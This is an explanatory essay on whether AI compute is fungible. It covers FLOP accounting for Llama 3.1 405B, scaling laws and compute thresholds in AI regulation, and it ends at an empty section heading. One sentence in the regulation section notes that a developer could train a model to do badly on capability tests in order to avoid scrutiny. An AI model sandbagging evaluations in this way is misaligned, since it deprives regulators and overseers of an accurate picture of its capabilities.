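# Whether AI compute is a fungible resource, and what floating-point operation counts leave out

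## What people mean by "compute" and how it is counted

Compute is the resource AI systems use to calculate. Developers use it to train a model, and they or their customers use more each time somebody runs the model. People now usually measure the size of an AI project by its compute. Researchers chart its growth, governments have written rules that apply only to models above a compute threshold, and in August 2026 a US financial regulator asked the public how a futures market in compute might work. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values.

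Measuring compute in a common unit suggests that it is interchangeable, like kilowatt-hours of electricity or tonnes of copper. People disagree about whether it is, partly because they use the word "compute" to mean different things.

### One word, several things

Gupta and Ranjan (2024) report in *A Primer on Compute*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, that "compute" has no widely accepted definition. They found writers using the word for a measure of speed, for the chips themselves, and for the whole stack of chips, software and data centres. The AI Now Institute's *Compute* page also gives two meanings, a number of calculations and the resources that perform them.

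The broadest common definition, from the online forum LessWrong's glossary entry *Compute*, covers whatever a computer needs to run software, including processing power, memory, networking and storage. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, compute governance researcher Lennart Heim defines compute used much more narrowly, as "a quantity of operations", though he acknowledges that people also use the word for a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, uses compute as an umbrella term for both the hardware and the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.

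"Compute" can also mean access to computing power. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, uses it this way. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) concerns contracts that would follow the price of such access. Someone who buys access typically gets time on hardware that somebody else owns, such as an hour on one of NVIDIA's B200 chips. The CFTC adds in a footnote that it uses "compute", "compute capacity" and "compute services" interchangeably.

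Suppose a company has a warehouse of ten thousand AI chips that nobody has switched on. It has a great deal of compute by LessWrong's definition, but has used none by Heim's. The Institute's definition gives either answer, depending on the sense, and the CFTC would become interested once the company offered to rent out time on the chips. "Compute" can therefore mean operations, hardware or rented chip time, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. For example, the company can store a chip for a year and then use it, but it can't store or resell operations.

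### What it would mean for compute to be fungible

A good is fungible when any unit of it can replace any other without adjustment, for a stated purpose. The CFTC has asked the public how far units of compute are fungible "across producers without adjustment", and what grades or quality adjustments would be necessary if they are not. Its preliminary view is that compute may not yet qualify. The request also quotes a 1982 US Supreme Court opinion on how 19th-century exchanges traded farm goods. Traders dealt in graded commodities, and the exchanges fixed the quantity, the quality, and the time and place of delivery, so only the price was left to negotiate. Fungibility of this sort depends partly on people defining the grades.

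The words "for a stated purpose" matter because compute raises at least three separate questions. The first is whether two units can do the same job, since a chip may be fast enough for a model but have too little memory to hold it. The second is whether two units produce the same result, since two developers can use the same number of operations and end up with one model better than the other. The third is whether two units sell for the same price. The CFTC understands that compute prices can differ greatly between providers, regions and types of contract.

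The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Two identical chips in different countries can run the same program and produce the same result but rent at different prices, and chips that rent at the same hourly price may not be able to run the same programs. Much of the argument about whether compute is fungible comes from people answering different questions on this list.

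### Chips, parameters and tokens

An ordinary computer runs on a central processing unit, which does tasks largely one after another. AI developers rely on accelerators, chips built to do many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images in games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised and are built to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that make up AI models.

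Heim describes any computer as three connected parts. Logic does the arithmetic, memory holds the numbers, and an interconnect carries numbers between them. A FLOP count measures only the arithmetic. If the interconnect delivers numbers too slowly, the logic sits idle, and faster logic will not help.

Training sets a model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. To train a language model, a program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce output.

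Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because Meta published unusually full details about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 accelerators. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so no single H100 can hold the model, however many operations per second the chip performs.

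Tokens are also a slightly inconsistent measure of text. The Llama Team's new tokeniser averages 3.94 characters of English text per token, up from 3.17 in the previous generation, so a model of a given size processes about 24 per cent more text for nearly the same number of operations.

### A distance and a speed

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Heim compares the number of operations in a program to the length of a journey, which isn't enough to tell how long the trip will take because that also depends on the vehicle.

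The abbreviation "FLOPs" is ambiguous because the final "s" can stand for a plural or for "second". Netlib's *Terms*, an old teaching slide, uses "flops" for operations and "flop/s" for the rate, but few people follow this convention. Gupta and Ranjan use "flops" for the rate. The Llama Team gives the model's training total as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs and, in a table of hardware settings, lists the speed of each chip as 400 "TFLOPs", meaning 400 trillion operations per second. Dividing a total by a speed gives a time. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, one chip would need about 38 billion seconds, or about 1,200 years, for Meta's training run, if it had enough memory. A reader who thought both figures were in the same unit would mistake the 38 billion for a ratio.

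Some researchers avoid the problem by using a compound unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 440,000 petaflop/s-days.

Even what counts as one operation depends on convention. The Netlib slide counts an addition or a multiplication as 1 flop, a square root or a division as 4 and a logarithm as 8. The multiply-add, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, matters more for AI. The appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that some people count it as one operation and others as two. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to compute accounting, this choice is the most common reason papers' counts differ by a factor of two. Chip makers' specifications and the standard formula for training compute both count it as two.

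### Counting from the model

That formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper on how the performance of language models depends on their size, their data and their training compute. It applies to dense transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens,

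training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the sum of a 2 and a 4. The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. A layer of the network turns a list of k numbers into a list of n numbers, using a grid of k × n parameters. To compute each output, the chip multiplies each of the k inputs by its own parameter and adds the products, which takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions. A layer with 3 inputs and 2 outputs has 6 parameters and needs 6 multiplications and 4 additions, or 10 operations in all. When k is in the thousands, the one missing addition per output is negligible, so the layer needs about 2kn operations, or two per parameter. Across all the layers, the forward pass therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

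The 4 belongs to the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Starting from the error in the prediction, the chip goes back through the layers, and at each one it does two matrix multiplications. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which the training program needs for the update. Each is as large as the multiplication in the forward pass and costs another 2 operations per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B the rule gives

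6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the total that Meta published.

By the same reasoning, inference takes about 2N operations per token, because a finished model needs only the forward pass. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 810 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. Training takes 6N per token, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, or about 47 trillion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that for widely used systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

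The rule leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues exclude them because they found that their scaling laws were cleaner when they did. The omission hardly matters in a model this large, where one such table has about 2 billion entries, half a per cent of the total.

They also leave out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Comparing tokens takes operations that involve no parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. In their formula, the ratio of these operations to the rest is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta did the standard part of its pre-training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the omission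 is about 4 per cent. At 131,072 tokens, the longest sequences in Meta's training, it would be about two thirds.

*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* has an attention term twice as large as Kaplan and colleagues', perhaps because they count only each token's comparisons with earlier tokens and leave out the unused half. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for this same model give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence. The 6N rule gives 1.99 × 10^16, about 8 per cent less. At NVIDIA's figure, the total for all 15.6 trillion tokens would be 4.1 × 10^25. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N has to be the number used per token.

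### Counting from the hardware

Developers do not always publish the number of parameters or tokens. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues therefore give a second method beside the first, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out both at length. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, and many of the published figures on training compute are its estimates. The second method starts from the machines:

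training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilisation.

The peak is a theoretical maximum. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices, and each can do 1,024 operations per clock tick. The engineering reference page *peak FLOPS* multiplies these by a clock speed of 1.83 billion ticks per second to get 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion. NVIDIA also doubles the advertised figure for matrices in which two of every four values are zero, although the same page points out that the chip skips the zeros and does no more arithmetic. An estimator has to pick the peak that fits the run. When a paper omits the number format, Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes say one can often guess it, since models from before 2019 typically used 32 bits.

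Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves in useful model arithmetic. Chips lose time waiting for numbers from memory or results from other chips. When many chips work in sequence, each passing results to the next, some are also idle at the start and end of each round. Because of these losses, the ten GPUs in Heim's example, each with a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s, deliver less than 100 trillion together. Meta's Llama Team reached 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 8,192 chips, a utilisation of 43 per cent. On 16,384 chips the speed fell to 400 trillion per chip, or 41 per cent, because the team kept the number of tokens in each training step constant and each group of chips had less to do. Doubling the number of chips therefore raised the total speed by a factor of about 1.86. Utilisation fell to 38 per cent with the longest sequences.

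The word "useful" excludes work that a chip does twice. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Doing this throughout adds another forward pass and raises the cost from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, a third more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers leave these repeats out, since they save memory and add nothing to the model's capability. That is a sensible rule for anyone who wants to compare models. For someone who wants to know how hard the chips worked it gives the wrong answer, and engineers keep a separate measure, hardware utilisation, that includes the repeats. (Meta managed without recomputation on the 8,192-token sequences.)

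### Why the two methods disagree

Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page reproduces, gives the training time of the 405-billion-parameter model as 30.84 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip. At the chip's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that the Llama Team measured on 16,384 chips, they would yield 4.4 × 10^25, which is 17 per cent more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from the first method. At the measured speed, 16,384 chips would finish the first method's total in 67 days, while the model card's GPU-hours amount to 78 days on the same number of chips.

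The two methods should give the same answer. Utilisation is the number of model operations divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time, so multiplying it by chips, time and peak speed should return the original count. The results can differ only if the two calculations cover different work or different hours. Attention probably accounts for some of the gap. With NVIDIA's figure for each sequence, the first method gives 4.1 × 10^25 operations, and the gap shrinks to about 7 per cent.

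The rest may be time that was counted even though the chips were not training the model. During the run, the Llama Team logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, 72 from faults in GPU memory and 54 from software bugs. After each one, the team had to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the training done since. The model card's hours may also include training after the main run. Meta's published figures do not show how much each contributed.

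Outsiders usually have less information. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent, and when a developer reports no figure, it estimates one from similar models of the same period. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Using the chip's peak 8-bit rate instead of its 16-bit rate would cause a larger error, doubling the estimate. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats the hardware method as a first assessment that narrows down which models need a closer count.

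Both methods also require deciding which work belongs to the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning, in which developers adapt the model with much smaller sets of examples. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count everything a project spends, except for ready-made open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

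The choice of which operations to count can matter more for small models than for large ones. Meta used its largest Llama 3 model to improve the smaller ones, and counting only the operations in a small model's own training run leaves out that contribution. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute in AI regulation, says fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pre-training, but mentions that fine-tuning Swift, a small robotics model, took about twice as much compute as pre-training it.

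According to the same paper, the exact method probably matters little, because the compute used in the final large training run was then growing about fourfold a year. This seems right for charts of long-run growth, since the 17 per cent difference between the two figures for Llama 3.1 405B equals about six weeks of growth at that pace. The method matters more for a developer whose model is within 17 per cent of a legal limit, because it could determine which side of the limit the model falls on.

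## The case for treating compute as one quantity

People treat training compute as one quantity because it predicts how well a model will perform. They know that two careful counts of it can differ by 17 per cent, but errors of that size are tiny beside the differences between models. Epoch AI gives this view its strongest form in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI might change the economy. The simulation tracks AI capabilities with a single variable, effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. Epoch AI calls this variable a "sufficient statistic", meaning a number that contains everything the data can reveal about some unknown. Epoch AI acknowledges that the variable leaves out the supply of data and the limits on running work in parallel, but holds that few other factors predict progress as well.

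### Scaling laws

Much of the evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and researchers average this over a large sample of text.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that

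loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. The formula applies when the model is the best size for its budget, the data are ample and the batches are small enough. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues trained nearly all the models on the same collection of web text, with the same tokeniser and mostly on passages of 1,024 tokens. The formula has no term for the number format or the make of chip. The shape of a transformer hardly affected its loss. One with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. LSTMs, an older type of network, did as well as transformers on tokens early in a passage but worse on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that C₀ depends on the tokeniser and has no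 fundamental meaning, so the formula can't be used to compare the losses of models that divide text differently.

It isn't obvious why one number should be enough even under these conditions, since a developer can spend the same budget on a large model and little text or on a small model and a lot of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that includes both choices:

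loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The researchers estimate the remaining constants from their runs.

With a budget of C ≈ 6ND, a developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to train it on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The larger model cuts the second term by about α per cent, while the shorter training raises the third by about β per cent. At the best split the gain equals the cost, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in the same proportion at every budget and shrink together, which gives

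lowest loss for budget C = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is another constant. N and D have dropped out, so compute alone predicts the loss, provided that the developer always splits the budget in the best way.

To find the best split of compute between model size and training tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment they chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes and adjusted the number of tokens to keep total compute the same. Loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, which grew roughly with the square root of the budget, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. Two other ways of analysing the runs gave similar answers.

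Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that, for a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues' results called for 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. They trace part of the disagreement with their own results to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model. Loss is higher partway through a long schedule than at the end of a schedule planned to finish at that point, so shorter runs looked worse than they were.

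They then tested their result against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Using the same amount of compute, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. The team also changed the optimiser and the mix of text, so the split between parameters and tokens was not the only difference. Still, the gap suggests that total compute alone doesn't determine performance. Gopher was about four times too large, and smaller errors in the split matter less. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model somewhat above or below the best size needs little extra compute to reach the same loss.

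Training budgets have grown since both studies. Meta's budget for Llama 3.1 405B was more than 12,000 times the largest of the nine that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. From their smaller runs, they projected that a budget of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would suit a model of 520 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. With slightly more compute, Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, although Meta used about 39 tokens per parameter and the projection implies about 21. Developers may have good reason to train a smaller model for longer than the formula recommends, because it is cheaper to run. *GATE* mentions this practice, called "overtraining". Developers with the same training budget may therefore deliberately choose different splits between parameters and tokens.

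*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the data, challenges the confidence intervals in the 2022 study. One method in that study put the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute between 0.454 and 0.455, which does not overlap with the range of 0.462 to 0.534 from the nine-budget experiment. The dispute is about how to divide a budget and does not affect the finding that a larger budget lowers the loss.

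*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents the scaling laws, and adds that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few per cent. Both it and *GATE* rely on the 2020 and 2022 experiments for the link between compute and loss. They are evidence that researchers still use the laws, but this supports the laws less strongly than a new test at the scale of today's models would.

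### Errors in the count and differences between models

Since the laws hold within one family of models, anyone who applies them across companies has to assume that the companies build similar things. They largely do, since most large language models are transformers and many developers buy their chips from the same firm. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) assumes in a rough calculation that NVIDIA supplies about 80 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The similarity of chips matters more when an estimator counts from the hardware than when they count from the model, because the product 6ND is the same on any hardware. People can therefore use 6ND to compare Chinchilla, which was trained on Google's TPUs, with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on NVIDIA's GPUs.

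Suppose an outsider does this and makes two mistakes. The developer used 16-bit numbers, but the outsider uses the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which doubles the estimate. The outsider also assumes 45 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 30 per cent, which multiplies the estimate by another 1.5 and brings it to three times the true value.

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, tripling the compute divides the loss by 3^0.050, or about 1.056, so the outsider predicts a loss about 5 per cent too low. For a run of one petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, and the outsider would expect 2.52. At those losses, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 7 per cent and 8 per cent respectively. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. The outsider's error is seven times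 as large, which is too much for a researcher comparing two training methods. But it is small compared with the change in loss over the whole eight orders of magnitude of compute, where the formula predicts a fall by a factor of 2.5.

The 5 per cent figure also makes the count look slightly better than it is. Kaplan and colleagues' formula lets the loss fall towards zero, while the 2022 formula includes a part, E, that no amount of compute can remove. A given error is therefore a larger share of the loss that developers can still reduce than of the total loss.

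Operation counts can rank models correctly even when they are quite inaccurate. Llama 3.1 405B took about 66 times as much training compute as Gopher. If someone overcounted Gopher by a factor of three and undercounted Llama by the same factor, Llama's count would still be about seven times Gopher's. Errors of up to a factor of three in either direction cannot change the order of two models whose true totals differ by more than a factor of nine. If everyone makes the same mistake, such as counting a multiply-add as one operation instead of two, the order never changes.

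Many comparisons pass this test because training compute has grown so fast. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports fourfold yearly growth, a rate at which two leading models made two years apart differ by a factor of about 16. A threefold error equals about nine and a half months of that growth. Two rival models from the same year may differ by much less than a factor of nine, and then we can't tell from the counts which one used more compute.

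Shiller relies on this kind of reasoning in one of his two approaches to estimating how many "digital minds" could exist by 2050. Digital minds are AI systems with traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that make them candidates for moral consideration. He projects the total speed of the world's AI chips in FLOP/s, guesses how much of it people will devote to digital minds, and divides that amount by the speed one mind might need.

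He acknowledges that operations on numbers with fewer bits take fewer resources but are less useful, that the value of a chip's speed depends on memory bandwidth and on whether the work can run in parallel, and that brains do no floating-point arithmetic. He still adopts FLOP/s, "setting aside the above concerns", because he trusts other parts of the estimate less. His scenarios for 2050 range from about 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, and the share for digital minds ranges from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Together these span more than eight orders of magnitude. His table rates the H100 at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, about double its ordinary peak, apparently because he used NVIDIA's advertised figure for matrices in which half the values are zero. This doubling makes no practical difference to a range that wide.

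Shiller has a good reason to keep FLOP/s as his unit, but it differs from the one that scaling laws provide. He has no experiments that link FLOP/s to the number of minds. He argues only that a better unit would not make his forecast much more certain.

### A first filter for regulators

Regulators have to decide which models deserve attention before anyone knows what those models can do. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, proposes using training compute as an "initial filter". A developer who used more than a set number of operations to train a model would notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the required safety measures would depend on the results. The Institute for Law and AI makes a similar proposal in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, where compute triggers closer scrutiny but is not by itself a measure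 of risk.

The main attraction of counting operations is that it can be done before training, once the developer has chosen the number of parameters and tokens. Anyone who had seen Meta's final plan for Llama 3.1 405B could have worked out the 3.8 × 10^25 operations before the run began. Capability tests come after the developer has spent the money, and testers have no standard method. The Institute adds that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on a test. Cutting compute is a less attractive way to avoid regulation, because with the same methods it produces a worse model.

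Outsiders can also check the count. Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and a regulator could use those records without seeing the model's design. The Institute calls compute objective and quantifiable for such reasons. Until people agree on what to include, though, the number is open to dispute.

Using more compute also costs more, so a high limit spares universities and small companies. At a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million and 10^26 cost $70 million, excluding staff and any work outside the final large run. They call the price optimistic, and their cost estimates are probably too low. At the same price, the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported would cost about $56 million, or roughly $15 million per 10^25 operations, which is twice their estimate. Either figure still implies a large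 gap in spending between a leading developer and a university laboratory.

Regulators use rough filters in other areas too. Heim and Koessler give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. A platform's number of users is a weak indicator of how harmful it is, but it helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine first.

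They call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because it correlates imperfectly with loss, as loss does with capabilities and capabilities do with risk. Methods applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which is a bigger problem for the filter than a threefold error in the count. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

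Some dangerous models need little compute. The Institute describes MegaSyn, a drug-design program that came up with tens of thousands of highly toxic molecules in less than six hours when people reversed its goal to search for them. A compute threshold meant for large language models would miss a program like this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly argues that lawmakers use these thresholds mainly because they easily pick out potentially dangerous models in advance, "albeit imperfectly".

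If a regulator overcounts a harmless model's compute, the developer has to pay for unnecessary tests, though Heim and Koessler would let it drop any precautions that turn out not to be needed. A dangerous model may go untested if the regulator undercounts its compute. A regulator who fears that counts could be three times too low can set the limit three times lower, but will then examine more harmless models. The Institute suggests a similar safety buffer to allow for improvements after pre-training.

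### When one number is enough

The case for treating compute as one quantity is strongest when comparing language models of the same general design, whose developers used similar data and number formats and divided their budgets in similar ways. The models' compute totals also have to differ by more than the likely errors, unless whoever uses the count can correct a mistake later. A ranking of leading models built two or more years apart will often meet these conditions. A comparison of two models from the same year with similar totals usually won't, and neither will a rule that bans a model based on its compute alone.

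The argument from scaling laws also applies only to operations that chips have already performed. Anyone who owns or rents chips first has to check whether those chips can do the work. A single H100 could not have trained Llama 3.1 405B, however long it ran, because it can't hold the model in its memory.

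## The case against a single count

Some critics of FLOP counts would replace the single number with several measures, such as speed, memory and test results. Others would keep one number but correct it, for example by converting every chip into an equivalent number of H100s. Writers often merge these positions because both start from the complaint that equal counts can stand for unequal things. But they differ on whether a single number can be good enough, which the first group doubts.

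### Hooker's argument

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that regulators should stop relying on compute alone. She was responding to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that set a fixed limit of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to the EU's AI Act, which set one of 10^25 floating-point operations.

She argues that a fixed limit makes sense only if regulators can predict how risk grows with compute, and she thinks they can't. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, such as cleaner data, fine-tuning, and training small models on text generated by larger ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. A new design could change the relationship again,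 as the transformer did.

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training, for instance by having it write out its reasoning or by picking the best of several attempts. These methods use compute during inference, which a training total doesn't include. Hooker argues that scaling laws don't justify the limit either, because they predict loss and not particular abilities. Performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. She concludes that any fixed limit will probably end up too high or too low. She suggests that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures.

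Some of her evidence is about model size rather than compute. She notes that Aya 23 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But by the 6ND rule, the smaller model would use just as much training compute if its developers trained it on 22 times as much text. A small model that beats a large one therefore doesn't prove that compute matters less than it did. The leaderboard figures have the same weakness because they group models by parameters.

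Hooker's claims about hardware are much milder than those about risk, and one of them supports using FLOP. Training a given model takes the same number of operations on any machine, which she considers an advantage as chips become more varied. She objects that the rules don't specify what to count. The US order gave integer operations the same weight as floating-point ones, although low-precision arithmetic often makes a model worse. The EU's rule mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who used integers might escape it.

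Hooker also asks whether the total for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert (the parts of the network that different tokens pass through) or only those active when the model runs, and she recommends including every expert. The 6ND rule already does this for training, because the total includes the operations of whichever experts each token passes through.

Clearer rules could settle most of these questions about the unit, but they would not address her argument about risk. Two developers could count operations the same way and use the same amount of compute, and one might still release a far more dangerous model because it skipped safety training.

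### When operations don't predict cost

Hooker is mainly concerned with what developers gain from their operations. Other researchers favour several measures because of the resources that operations use. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared models by parameter count, operation count and speed, and found that the three measures can rank them differently.

For a similar number of operations per image, an EfficientNet image-recognition model has fewer parameters than a Swin Transformer but runs more slowly on an NVIDIA V100 chip. The EfficientNet is therefore more efficient by parameter count, the Swin Transformer is more efficient by speed, and the two are about equal by operation count. EfficientNets were designed to keep the number of operations low, but this did not make them fast.

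Speed also depends on how many operations a chip can do at once. Dehghani and colleagues trained one image model with 48 layers and another with fewer, wider layers. The two had similar numbers of parameters and operations, and the 48-layer model looked clearly better relative to those counts. But the wider model was not necessarily worse when they were compared on speed. A chip has to finish one layer before it starts the next, but can do much of the work within a layer in parallel.

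Dehghani and colleagues consider parameter counts the most misleading measure. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each as a token. With patches 8 pixels wide, one such model has 86.5 million parameters, needs 78.5 billion operations per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds on Google's TPUs. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has more parameters, 95.3 million, but needs only 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds. The operation count tracks speed fairly well here, since the second version needs 84 times fewer operations and runs 65 times faster.

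The measures mostly agree within one family of models, which is also where scaling laws work best. They diverge when developers change the design. Splitting a model's matrices into smaller ones can remove 75 per cent of the operations and still make the model slower on a GPU, because the chip's software handles one large multiplication better than several small ones. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that operation counts often fail to predict real-world efficiency.

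Timing the model instead creates a different problem, since the result depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill. Dehghani and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report every measure they have, which is sensible advice for a paper that compares two models but harder to follow for someone adding up a country's computing power.

### A separate model for each chip design

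A more ambitious replacement for the single count would track each kind of chip separately. GPUs and TPUs keep most of a model's parameters in memory beside the chip's logic. Groq and Cerebras instead build fast memory into the chip, and other companies do arithmetic inside the memory or wire one model into the circuits. A chart of GPU memory bandwidth can't show how fast a Groq chip will be, because Groq's design doesn't use that kind of memory.

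Supporters of this approach argue that even one operation means different things on different chips. FuriosaAI's accelerator works with tensor contractions, which extend matrix multiplication to grids with more dimensions, so it can do more arithmetic with each number it fetches. Their argument is compatible with Hooker's point that the count is the same on any machine, because a multiplication is the same piece of arithmetic on any chip. Chips differ in how much data they have to move for each multiplication, and so in how close they come to their peak speeds.

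Researchers would keep a profile of each design and record what currently limits it. For GPUs, the main limit is utilisation. Groq's on-chip memory is expensive and takes up a lot of space, so a large model needs many chips. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer and is limited by how many its manufacturer can produce. The researchers would then estimate how much each design could improve if its main limit were removed.

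They would also track changes in chip factories and in how customers run their chips. An operator can have some chips process users' prompts and others generate the answers, with each group set up for its task. This raises output without changing any chip's peak speed, so a count of peak FLOP/s would not show the gain.

The idea has drawn mixed reactions. It isn't clear who needs such a detailed picture, and a small team could exhaust itself trying to cover every design in depth. Some people would prefer a more general unit. One candidate comes from information theory and measures how much uncertainty about the answer an operation removes. Multiplying by a number already known to be zero removes none, so it would count as no work. The same unit could apply to ordinary, noisy and analogue chips. But the amount of work would depend on the data, so a specification sheet could give only an upper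 limit.

Utilisation also matters because operators or intruders might be able to get more computation from the same number of chips. If well-run chips achieve about half their peak speed, some of the other half might be usable. Probably not all of it is, since chips lose part of that speed waiting for data.

Proposals that use several measures can rank two systems only when one is at least as good on every measure, or when somebody decides how much each measure matters. *MI300X vs H100*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives AMD's MI300X 192 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 trillion bytes per second. The same firm's *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives NVIDIA's B200 180 gigabytes and 8 trillion bytes per second. The MI300X is better for a model that needs 190 gigabytes on one chip, and the B200 is better for a smaller model that has to answer quickly. A regulator who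 wants a single limit for both chips has to weigh memory against speed, which produces one number again. Hooker's index would also need somebody to choose weights for its measures.

### Converting every chip into H100s

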